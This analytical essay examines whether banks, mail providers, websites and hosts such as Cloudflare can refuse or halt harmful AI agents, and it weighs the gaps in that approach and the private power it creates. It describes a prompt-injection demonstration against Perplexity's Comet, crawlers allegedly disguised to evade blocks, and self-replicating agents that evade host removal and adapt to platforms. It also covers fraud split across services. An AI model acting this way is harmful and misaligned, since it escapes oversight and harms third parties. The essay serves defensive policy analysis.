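# Stopping AI Agents at the Services They Act Through

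## How an agent's action reaches a service someone else owns

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. A chatbot can suggest flights, while an agent can also open the airline's website, compare fares and buy a ticket. By the spring of 2026 people were running agents on their own computers, most visibly OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. That autumn Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents that run on company servers.

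Most of what people want from an agent happens on equipment that belongs to someone else. Money moves when a bank changes an entry in its ledger, and a message arrives when the recipient's mail provider accepts it. A counterparty service, or service for short, is a system with another owner in which the agent's action takes effect. Banks, mail providers, websites and cloud companies all run such systems. Because the owner can decline an action, some people argue that services are the last place where anyone can refuse a harmful one, after the model's developer and the user have failed to prevent it. Opponents reply that this approach has too many gaps and gives private companies too much power. Both arguments depend on what a service receives from an agent and what it can do in response.

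### A laptop, a model and an instruction

Suppose a baker has installed an agent on her laptop. The agent combines an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with a controlling program that connects the model to her files, browser and mail. The model runs on the laptop itself. She types one instruction telling the agent to find a new flour supplier, email it, pay for a first order, review the supplier on a public site once the flour arrives, and start a cloud server for a page where customers can order bread.

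The model only produces text, so when a step needs an action, it writes a tool call. TweakTown's *OpenClaw*, an account of running the program of that name at home, describes a tool call as information in a set structure that triggers an action in other software. The controlling program carries out the call and adds the result, such as a web page, an error message or a receipt, to the model's next input. The model then writes the next call. Only the baker has any say in this process until a call sends a request off the laptop.

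In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare, a company that filters visitors for many websites, sorts the information that then reaches a server into three groups. The visitor must send its network address and usually sets up an encrypted connection. It may also send optional information, such as its browser's name or a login. The server adds its own observations, such as the time and the visitor's rough location. None of this includes the baker's instruction or reliably shows that a model is choosing the steps. Some agents sign their requests under a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, so that a site can check who operates them, but the baker's agent does not.

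With this information a service has several ways to refuse:

- block the request, returning an error in place of what it asked for;
- challenge it, by demanding a puzzle, a code from a phone or a fresh login first;
- slow it down with a rate limit, a cap on how many actions one account, address or key may take in a given time;
- hold it, accepting the request but delaying its effect until a check or a member of staff clears it;
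- revoke a credential, so that a password, session or API key (a secret string that a program presents in place of a password) no longer works;
- suspend the account, which cuts off everything under that name;
- reverse an effect that has already happened, by refund, deletion or shutdown.

### Five steps on other people's machines

Finding a supplier takes a few dozen requests to a search engine and to millers' websites. Those companies' servers send the pages and receive the address of the baker's home connection, which her own browsing also uses. If the agent drives her browser, they also receive any session she has open with them. A site might block an address that makes ten times as many requests as the rest, though Cloudflare notes that a site may allow more from an address that many people share, such as 100 requests a second where one visitor may make 10. The site has to refuse a request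 before it sends the page. Afterwards it cannot take the page back, and it usually cannot know whether a person is reading it or a program is copying it.

The email leaves through the baker's account at her mail provider, which can see much more than the miller's website could, including the account, the credential, the recipients, the pace of sending and usually the text. The provider can hold an unusual message, limit the number sent per day, revoke the program's access or suspend the account. The message then goes to the miller's mail provider, a separate company whose own filters can reject it or file it as spam. An agent could bypass the baker's provider by running a mail server on the laptop, but not the miller's provider, which hosts the mailbox. After delivery, the baker's provider cannot reliably recall the message.

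Messaging services can have more trouble separating an agent from its owner. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, the blogger thezvi passes on a warning from Rahul Sood that WhatsApp had no separate type of account for bots, and that OpenClaw used its owner's phone number. Suspending the account would therefore affect the owner as much as the agent.

The agent on the baker's laptop can only request a payment, for example through her banking session or by entering her card number in the miller's checkout form. Her bank receives the account, the payee and the amount. It can decline the payment, hold it, ask her to confirm it on her phone or freeze the account, and sometimes it can get the money back. The company that runs the miller's checkout can also refuse the payment.

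The review becomes an entry in the review site's database. The site has the account's history, the network address and the text, and it can reject the review, queue it for a moderator, delete it later or suspend the account. Suspension is a weak penalty here because, as Cloudflare points out, a blocked visitor on the open web can come back under a new account with its reputation intact. A second bank account with money in it is much harder to get.

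The cloud server is a rented computer in the provider's data centre, and the agent starts it by sending a request with an API key. An agent can sometimes get the key itself. Computerworld (2026) reported that Cloudflare now lets agents open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive a token for deploying code, once a human has accepted the terms of service. The provider knows the account, the payment method and every request made with that key. It can also switch the server off, which is the most complete remedy in the example. This matters because a server can run a second copy of the agent, which would keep running after the baker closed her laptop. The provider could stop that copy, but not the one on the laptop.

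Any of these steps could serve a bad purpose and look much the same from outside. The email could carry a false invoice, the review could be a lie and the server could send spam. Each service has a record of only its own step. The bank has a payment to a miller and the review site has a five-star review, but the instruction that connects them stays on the laptop.

### Who can stop which agent

The baker's agent is fully local, with both the program and the model running on her laptop. TweakTown's writer used the same setup to first test OpenClaw, running a local model on a mini PC with 128 GB of memory. Only someone with control of the machine can halt such an agent. The model's developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and a service can refuse the agent's requests but cannot stop the program that sends them. An internet provider could disconnect the laptop, but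 that would also cut off the baker, and the loop between program and model would keep running.

OpenClaw more commonly runs as a local program that calls a model hosted on the model company's servers. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a program called the Gateway, which runs on the user's device, manages the connections to email and calendar, stores memory and preferences on the device, and sends the relevant information to whichever model the user has picked. At the time of thezvi's post, OpenClaw's documentation recommended Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, partly for its better resistance to prompt injection (hostile text in a message or web page that a model follows as if it were an instruction).

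If an agent uses a hosted model, the model company can also stop it by refusing to continue or by cancelling the user's key. That company receives the material for every step, which no bank or mail provider does. The user can restart the agent by switching to another model. FitzGerald reports that this takes a one-line command and that the choices include open models such as DeepSeek.

Hosted personal agents run the program, the model and the browser on a company's servers. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* describes a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a data centre) that holds both the agent and the person's data, and a checkout through Link, Stripe's payment service. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal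 agent* relays the company's claims that dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that each dot has its own virtual machine and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Here one company runs the agent and answers for it, and that company can halt everything by switching off the virtual machine. It can also refuse an action before any service receives a request. A dot with no assigned task does background research in a read-only mode. OpenAI says that a dot in this mode cannot send messages or control the browser on its own. Meta says that nothing leaves Muse for the internet unless a component it calls the Sentinel approves it. The baker's laptop has no such checkpoint unless she builds one.

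When an agent is hosted, the service can't see which customer it is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) illustrates this problem with Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. When a bank catches one client guessing passwords through her, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells the example. Rijo (2026) reports a partial fix in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare's customers can now act against one user behind a shared agent through a hashed user ID, a code that stands in for the person's account.

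Some hosted agents do not show that they are agents. For *How Agents Show Up*, Loosemore (2026) sent Muse through a small website he runs for looking up rubbish collection days and recorded its visits. Over five browser sessions, Muse came from what looked like American home connections on four different networks. It identified its browser as ordinary Chrome and gave no agent name or signature. Its sessions differed from human visits in that the browser drew graphics in software, while every human visitor's device reported a real graphics card. When Loosemore let Muse choose its own method, it used the site's interface for programs instead of the browser and named itself when the site asked. The test covered one account over three days, and Loosemore calls the work quick and dirty. Still, a site owner who saw only Muse's browser visits would not have known there was an operator to complain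 to.

A single agent can also be of more than one kind. A user can connect a dot to their own computer, and Maynard writes in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* that dots sign the requests they send from the cloud but not those they send when they fall back to the user's computer. Maynard works for Akamai, which sells protection against automated visitors. To a website, the same dot can therefore look like a known company's agent at one time and somebody's home browser at another.

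### Refusing an action and halting an agent

Suppose the miller's website blocks the baker's agent. The program receives an error page but keeps running. It passes the page's text to the model, and the model writes another call, which may retry the request, open the site in the baker's own browser, or try a different miller. OpenClaw also runs a scheduled check every 30 minutes by default, according to thezvi, so a job that failed at noon may start again at 12:30 without anyone prompting it.

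Maynard reports that OpenAI advises users whose dot is blocked in the cloud browser to have it try their connected computer. This is sensible help for a shopper whom a filter has turned away by mistake, and Maynard says retailers do hear such complaints. It also means that a block may close only one of two routes to the same site. Even a block that holds applies only to the service that imposed it. Amazon cut Muse off from its store on 20 September, but Loosemore was still sending Muse to his store in October.

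After a service refuses an agent, leaving the agent running is a problem only if it can find a substitute for that service. It can easily find another miller or review site. But if the bank refuses a payment and the agent can reach no other money, it can't pay anyone, and the bank has prevented the harm without shutting the agent down.

Halting, by contrast, stops the agent but doesn't undo what it has already done. When the baker closes her laptop, the loop ends, but the email stays in the miller's mailbox, the payment stands, the review stays up, and the cloud server keeps running at her expense. To undo any of this, she has to go to each service separately.

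### Actions that touch no service

Some harmful actions happen entirely on the user's machine, without passing through another company's equipment. According to Sood, OpenClaw can run any command on the computer (full shell access) and read and write files. With these powers, an agent can delete the baker's accounts, scramble her recipes or write malicious code. If the agent calls a hosted model, the model company might refuse to supply the next step. If the agent is fully local, the only defences are on or around the laptop: the operating system's permissions, an offline backup, or a separate computer for the agent. TweakTown warns against running OpenClaw on a system that holds sensitive information.

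An action that begins on the baker's laptop can still reach a service someone else owns. If the deleted files were in a folder that syncs with an online storage company, the deletion spreads to that company's servers, and the company may keep earlier versions and restore them. Theft of a private document also begins on the laptop, but the copy has to go somewhere. The baker's mail provider has a chance to stop it if it goes out through her account, but if it goes straight to a server the thief owns, the thief has no reason to refuse it.

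## The case for relying on services to stop harmful agents

A thief who runs his own server is an awkward case for any plan that relies on services, but most of the companies an agent deals with are not accomplices. Banks lose money to fraud, and a mail provider that lets spam through loses customers. The case for relying on services builds on this with four premises:

1. An agent affects other people mainly through systems that someone other than its user owns.
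2. The owner of such a system can refuse a request, whichever model is behind it.
3. The owner can refuse without any help from the model's developer.
4. Many owners already have staff who deal with abuse, and the law already requires some of them to act.

If all four hold, a harmful agent that gets past its developer and its user must still get past a company that can refuse to serve it. The best-known version of this argument is about email.

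### The phishing example

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the idea that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse bad requests. Their example was phishing emails, which pose as messages from someone the victim trusts. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she must click on a link. The text is an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences belong at "attack surfaces", the places where attackers put a model's output to use. For phishing, they thought the best defences were email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

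Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in 2025, extends the example to a whole attack. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes to them and uses stolen passwords to take over accounts. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's code.

The mail provider doesn't know the sender's plan either, so the case for services has to be that they are better placed than the model to detect harm. The provider can check where a link leads, and it can see whether the same account sent a near-identical message to 5,000 strangers, which a model writing one email at a time cannot. Besides services, Narayanan and Kapoor's defences against phishing include browser protections, operating system security and staff training.

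One 2024 assessment was that email scanners had "gradually gotten pretty good". *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, a July 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes senders who got past AI-based filters by padding their messages with harmless AI-generated text. The count of one million doesn't give a failure rate without the number of messages the filters caught. But the episode shows that attackers can use a model against the filter as well as against the victim.

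### Testing the premises

Chan, Wei and colleagues state the first premise in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), writing that restricting an agent's interactions restricts its potential negative impacts. They compare training a model to training drivers, and the systems around an agent to traffic lights and speed cameras. They discuss agents that act in digital environments, where the premise is most plausible.

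When an agent breaks into a system through a software flaw, the owner never gets to consider a request and can stop the agent only by having good security in place beforehand. The case for relying on services is also weaker when an agent only gives its user information and the user then does the harm offline. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the information is already on the internet, while the materials are hard to get. Laboratory suppliers can therefore screen orders, much as websites can refuse requests, but this doesn't help where the harm requires no purchase.

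The premise that an owner can refuse whichever model is behind a request seems to me the strongest of the four.

A bank can decline a transfer based on the payee and the amount, without knowing which model requested it. Controls on models are more fragile. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and notes that a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. It adds that small teams with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A mail filter still works after someone releases a new open-weight model, although it may catch less if the model writes more convincing emails.

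Without the developer's help, a service can refuse a harmful agent's requests but often can't trace the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected service has records of the harmful actions, source accounts and network traffic, while the company hosting the model has the logs that identify the customer. Neither can match its records to the other's. Hugging Face, for example, contained an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from its own traffic records.

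Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", a distinctive marker, in something the agent will read. For example, a support message could include a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. An authorised body then asks the model company to search its logs for that code within a narrow time window. An operator might rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so the researchers also tested markers that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Both kinds of marker work only if a model company keeps logs, so the protocol does not cover agents that run entirely locally, like the baker's.

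The argument assumes that services have the staff and legal duties to stop harmful agents, which is true of banks but much less true of other services. Chan and colleagues note that banks must check who their customers are and can freeze accounts and void fraudulent payments, whereas some other services know their users only by a pseudonym. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended. They also admitted in 2024 that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that the law has no way to make developers pay a share.

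Platforms' legal duties over agents may grow. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that letting agents interact unmoderated on a platform is a safety decision by its operator, and that courts should judge it under the same duty of care as a developer's decision to omit content filters. This is a proposal for how to apply the law, so it doesn't show that most platforms already have such a duty.

Even a well-staffed service may not hear from the person who was harmed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but they rarely received notice or a way to challenge the action. For example, if a baker's agent sent a miller a false invoice, the miller would be the one with a complaint, even though the baker holds the account with the service.

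### Why services come last for some agents

With a hosted agent, the model's developer, the companies that host the model and the agent, and the user can all step in before a service has to. The baker's fully local agent has no hosting companies, and she can replace its model with one whose safeguards somebody has removed. Then only she and the services can stop the agent, and if she means harm or is asleep while it runs, only the services can.

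Chan and colleagues write that no intermediary can monitor locally run agents, and suggest that counterparties report incidents instead. Their claim about monitoring fits fully local agents but is too broad for local programs that call a hosted model.

Many dangerous agents are not of that kind. Chocron and colleagues note that malicious operators also want the best models, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that running open-weight models at scale still takes specialised computing, typically in centralised clusters that most actors can't afford. A data centre's owner could therefore also interrupt a campaign of 10,000 agents, though not a single agent running on a mini PC. The same paper warns that peer-to-peer networks might eventually remove this option.

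Distribution also gives a few other people some control over models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware, finds that control over release timing and where users find models remains concentrated even when people run models locally. Whoever runs a popular download site could remove a dangerous model, but existing copies would remain.

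Services can also limit harm in ways other than refusing a request. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and propose "adaptation" at the last three stages. In their example, criminals send targeted phishing emails to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and restrict access to sensitive files (defence), and keep false documents on its servers so that the stolen material is less useful (remedy). A bank can likewise refuse to open an account, block a transfer or refund it later. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models.

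*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and later acknowledged that model training makes things harder for casual attackers.

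Their 2026 essay also argues against relying on any single chokepoint, because one failure there is enough to defeat the defense. The argument for services should likewise be read as a case for having many separate owners who can each refuse an agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), research for the Australian government, compares three settings in which agents deal with one another: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. From each setting to the next, control moves further from the organisation that deployed the agent and towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure. That supports looking beyond the operator, but much of the control described is collective, and a single shop or mail provider can't supply it.

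### When a refused agent goes elsewhere

One objection is that a refused agent will try another service or return to the same one under a new name. Chan and colleagues cite a US case in which one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Blocking any one account would have done little to stop the fraud.

Refusals raise the cost of trying again. Suppose a spammer pays $2 for each new mail account and earns an average of one cent per message. An account must send more than 200 messages to make a profit. If the provider closes accounts after 150, the spammer loses 50 cents on each one, even though every account got some spam through. The provider doesn't have to catch all the spam or know which model wrote it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish this kind of deterrence, which makes an attack harder to carry out, from deterrence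 by threat of punishment.

The calculation changes when each success is worth thousands of dollars, or when agents make new accounts cheaper to open. It also assumes that somebody is tracking the cost. A malfunctioning agent may keep retrying at a loss, so the service can block it but can't deter it. Attackers turned away by a large bank may also move to the under-defended schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about.

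Refusals can also leave evidence. Each new attempt may add an account, a payment or a network address to some company's records, which investigators can use along with legal process to find the person responsible. Chocron and colleagues consider such methods sufficient for individual incidents, but too slow for the number of incidents that agents could cause. Refusals might also speed up identification, because a service could presumably put a canary on the error page that the model receives. However, this would identify only agents that use a hosted model, and the records of a fully local agent's attempts may lead only to a false name and a borrowed connection.

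### Four conditions

Even if the premises hold, a particular service can stop a particular harm only under four conditions:

1. The service must recognise the agent, or at least the harmful act. A transfer to a known fraudster gives itself away, but a single false review may look like any other. Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels", which a provider could close during an outbreak of malicious software while people kept using the ordinary site. This works only if agents use the channel.
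2. It must limit the damage from whatever it fails to recognise. A cap on transfers binds an agent even when the bank takes it for a person. Reversing the action afterwards is another option, but Chan and colleagues warn that some harms are impossible to undo, and that easy reversals could make users and developers less careful.
3. It must act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, and which led to circuit breakers that halt trading. An exchange can install a rule like that in advance, whereas a complaints desk starts work only after someone has complained.
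4. The law and the service's own contracts must let it refuse. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes an agent as a proxy that uses its owner's account within the owner's permission, so a platform that blocks the agent also restricts a customer. Platforms may want to do so because of fraud, security or congestion, or to protect their commercial design. Users and agent companies may object that a blanket ban also blocks useful work.

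## Two objections to relying on services: gaps and private power

Few services meet all four conditions. Some critics conclude that a harmful agent will usually find a way round, by using a site with no defences, taking a route that nobody owns, or splitting its plan into pieces too small to look suspicious. Other critics worry more about the refusals that do happen, because many websites let the same company decide whom to refuse.

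### Weak services and permanent effects

Most websites have nothing like a bank's fraud team. The survey company W3Techs counts how many use a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front of a site and can filter its visitors. Its *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) reports that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare on 16 July 2026, as did 83.9% of those whose reverse proxy W3Techs could identify. These figures imply that about 72% of websites had no known reverse proxy. Some of that 72% have other protection, such as a filter run by their hosting company. But most sites can't assume that a specialist company is filtering the agents that visit them.

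A service without effective limits can fail quickly. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of a social network for agents, traces a flood of posts that all carried the same slogan on 31 January 2026. One test post appeared at 04:24 UTC. At 15:49 there were 199 posts in a single minute, and at 16:06 there were 4,999. The network had 17 minutes to respond between the first burst and the flood. Another 96 posts got through that evening.

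An agent can cause harm without its operator intending any. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's API and slows it down for everyone else. The API's owner can drop the requests but can't tell whose account is behind them, so it can't ask anyone to fix the agent.

Refusal is harder still when every request might be genuine. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that AI can make an ordinary action so easy to repeat that it overwhelms a system built for the volume people produce. A planning office that usually gets 30 objections to a new building might get 3,000, each worded differently and under a plausible name. The office doesn't have the staff to check them all, and discarding any of them could mean losing a real resident's letter.

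Rate limits and refunds do little when one action does all the damage. If an agent emails a patient's medical file to her employer, even a limit of one message a day would not prevent the harm. The mail provider would have to recognise the problem on the first attempt, with no earlier behaviour to compare it with, which is the kind of detection most services do worst.

### Routes with no owner willing to refuse

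A criminal who owns a server won't refuse to run his own agent on it, and some companies ask their customers few questions. A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and check, and it has no owner. Anyone with the right secret key can move the money in a wallet, and no company can decline the transfer or close the wallet.

Programs that run on such a ledger, called smart contracts, are just as hard to stop. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, note that not even a contract's author can recall it. Halting one rogue contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire network. Their paper is speculative design about agents that keep trading after their owners die, but it draws on a real project. Since 2024, Spore.fun has run AI agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and launch successor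 agents.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence from an owner:

1. A person pays for the agent and can end it by revoking its credentials.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off.
3. The agent copies itself to other hosts, so it survives the loss of any one of them.
4. The agent also changes its own code and tactics when platforms respond to it.

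The second level requires expected revenue to cover model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The third requires the agent to start new copies faster than hosts remove old ones. If each copy starts one new copy every ten days, and hosts find and remove a copy after six days on average, the agent's descendants die out. If hosts take fifteen days, the number of copies tends to grow. Hosts can therefore stop the growth without catching every copy, provided they remove copies quickly enough on average.

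Qu and colleagues concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs. Models have improved since then, so that figure is a poor guide to how long limited ability will hold agents back. Qu and colleagues also say that account suspensions, throttled APIs and policy changes already constrain deployed agents, which lends considerable support to the case for relying on services.

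A wallet also does less for an agent than its promoters claim. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but doesn't give it the ability to keep running. Whoever administers the servers can still shut them down. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the edges of the blockchain, where websites can stop listing an agent's tokens and the issuer of a stablecoin (a token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze the agent's holdings.

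An agent with no owner can do without a bank, but it still depends on other people's services, such as hosting. It needs only one host that takes cryptocurrency and doesn't look closely at its customers, while stopping it requires nearly every host to refuse. Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common such agents are, not whether they exist. A few surviving spammers would be tolerable, but a few survivors would matter much more if each could do grave damage.

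### A fraud that five companies each help with

An agent that uses only respectable services can still hide its purpose by giving each one a small part of the work. A fraudster could use such an agent to collect deposits on a flat he doesn't own.

| Company | What the agent does there | What the company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Property site | Copies the description from an old advertisement | One visitor reading one page |
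| Labour platform | Pays someone $25 to photograph the building | An ordinary errand |
| Classifieds site | Advertises the flat | An advertisement like the others |
| Mail provider | Answers 40 enquiries | A landlord writing to would-be tenants |
| Bank | Receives six deposits of $900 | A customer who lets property |

The six tenants lost $5,400 in total. Nobody at the five companies had evidence of fraud until a tenant arrived with a suitcase.

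The hired photographer knows no more than the companies do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, studies agents that recruit people through labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Someone who doesn't know about the crime may lack criminal intent, and the law doesn't treat an agent as capable of having any. One platform, RentAHuman, already lets agents post jobs for people. A listing there in February 2026 was for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona. The platform can do little to vet such an errand, because almost any errand could be part of a crime.

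*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines this kind of harm more strictly for personal information. A harm is compositional when every step is lawful in itself and necessary, and the whole sequence carries information from a harmless setting to one where it hurts the person concerned. The flat doesn't quite fit, because the advertisement is a fraud from the start even though the site can't tell. A better example would be a user asking an agent to send flowers to his former partner. The agent finds her new employer on a staff page and gets her address from a delivery confirmation. If she had moved away to avoid him, he now knows where she lives. Both companies acted within the law, and he may have meant only to apologise.

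The necessity condition helps the defender somewhat, though, because if every step is necessary, stopping any one of them prevents the harm. The classifieds site could ask for proof that an advertiser has the right to let the flat, and the fraud would fail whatever the other four companies did. Splitting the plan conceals it but also gives five companies a chance to stop it. However, honest landlords would have to go through the check too, and the agent could look for another classifieds site that doesn't require proof.

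### Pooling abuse reports

Services could also share warnings with each other. For example, when the first cheated tenant complains to the bank, the bank could alert the classifieds site, which could remove the advertisement before a seventh person pays. This would catch some plans that no single company could recognise.

The closest thing to such a scheme for agents is narrower. On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which runs the proof-of-personhood system World ID, published a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Biometric Update reports that under the framework a website would tell an agent's operator about the few users who abuse it, and the operator would have to act against them, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it grants an operator verified status, but has given no dates.

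In the flat example, the classifieds site would report the fraudster to the company that hosts his agent. That could work well, because a hosting company can look at the rest of the agent's activity. But a fully local agent has no operator apart from its user, so the site would have nobody else to report him to. Because reports go from a site to an operator, the scheme also doesn't connect the bank with the labour platform, which would have to combine what they know if nobody else holds the whole plan.

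Even if services exchanged information directly, they would need some way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI model services in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and conclude that stopping a task split across several identities takes something extra, such as a reliable way to link requests to one actor or a cost for each new identity. Banks have that to some degree because they check identities, but a classifieds site that asks only for an email address does not.

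An intermediary can lose the link between a request and whoever it is for, even when everyone involved is honest. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes an agent that calls a tool, which calls a second agent, which calls an API, and concedes that information about whom the work is for "can disappear" along the way.

A permanent identifier would make reports much easier to match, but it would also let companies track honest customers from one service to the next. Somebody would also have to decide which reports to believe, since a rival could file false ones. A better reporting system therefore gives more power to whoever runs it, and the other objection is about that power.

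### One company in front of many websites

Cloudflare is the obvious candidate. An undated edition of W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* puts its share of all websites at 24.7%, slightly above the July figure. Its share is lower among the most popular sites. Among sites with a known reverse proxy, W3Techs (2026) found that Cloudflare served 82.4% overall on 10 March, but 63.4% of those ranked in the top 1,000. Small sites depend on it most and are the least likely to have staff who would question its settings.

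Cloudflare serves a quarter of websites, but that does not mean it accounts for a quarter of all refusals, because each owner can choose what to block and some use Cloudflare mainly for speed. Still, a single decision at Cloudflare can change what a very large number of sites let in, especially where blocking is the default setting.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of visiting sites in disguise after they had told it to stay away (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT as on Perplexity, and ChatGPT read the site's robots.txt file (a list of what automated visitors may fetch) and stopped. OSnews quotes Cloudflare as saying it took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added detection for the disguised crawler to the managed rules it maintains for its customers.

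Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood the traffic. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, it said that Cloudflare might have wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million requests a day from BrowserBase, an outside browser service. Perplexity put its own use of that service at under 45,000 a day. Its broader argument was that an assistant, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk, fetches a page because a particular person has just asked a question. Fast Company Middle East reports that Perplexity therefore believes its agents should be able to reach anything their human user could. On this view, a company that confuses an assistant with a scraper "probably shouldn't be making decisions about what constitutes legitimate web traffic", as quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*.

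Perplexity has an obvious interest in this, and it made a similar argument when it accused Amazon of "bullying" over a shopping agent (Semafor, *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats*, 2025). But people who don't sell agents have made the case better.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, starts from the old idea that a browser is a "user agent", which works for the user and not for the site. People already use browsers to block advertisements, translate pages and enlarge text without asking the site's permission. A browser with a model inside is one more way of doing what the user wants. If a site may dictate which software its visitors use, it could forbid ad blockers by the same reasoning. It also matters little that the model usually runs on a company's servers, since the company could ship a weaker model to run on the user's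 own machine.

This is a strong argument against refusing an agent merely because it is an agent, but a weaker one for treating the agent exactly like its user. The same essay admits that traffic from a user's computer doesn't always reflect the user's wishes, since a browser's maker could send its own instructions through it. Outsiders can send instructions through it too. In a demonstration by Brave, another browser company, a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led it to hand over the user's account and email. An agent can also send requests far faster than a person. A site that welcomes the user could reasonably limit the agent's pace or ask for confirmation before a purchase.

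### The Agent Community critique and Cloudflare's other business

Signed requests could reduce the confusion by showing a site who operates an agent. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* agrees that signatures are the right foundation but objects to what Cloudflare has built on them. To become a "verified bot" or a "signed agent" (Cloudflare's label for user-directed agents whose platforms sign their requests), an operator must apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an entry if its traffic drops off and restores it when the traffic returns.

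A large company's agent will easily pass the traffic threshold, but the baker's agent never will, however well it behaves, because it makes only a few dozen requests when she needs flour. Agent Community calls this quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. It says Cloudflare's choices make commercial sense and also give the company a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, because agents get the best treatment inside Cloudflare's own network.

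Its proposed remedy is to divide up the job. The site would keep control of policy, the agent would carry its own identity, and anyone could verify a signature against a directory that no single company runs. Agents would also have standard ways to state their purpose and prove what terms they had accepted. The critique doesn't cover who would pay for a neutral directory or keep fraudsters out of it. Somebody would have to judge the applications, and Cloudflare's own directory, which has more than 800 entries, receives about 50 a week, according to Biometric Update.

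Cloudflare also makes products for AI agents. *Building the agentic cloud* (Lu and Wang, 2026) summarizes a week of its product launches for people who build and run agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the company's Browser Rendering among the remote browsers that agents use. On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets and optional identity for agents (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) also describes Cloudflare's Kitesurf, a browser made for agents, and its Monetization Gateway, which lets site owners charge agents.

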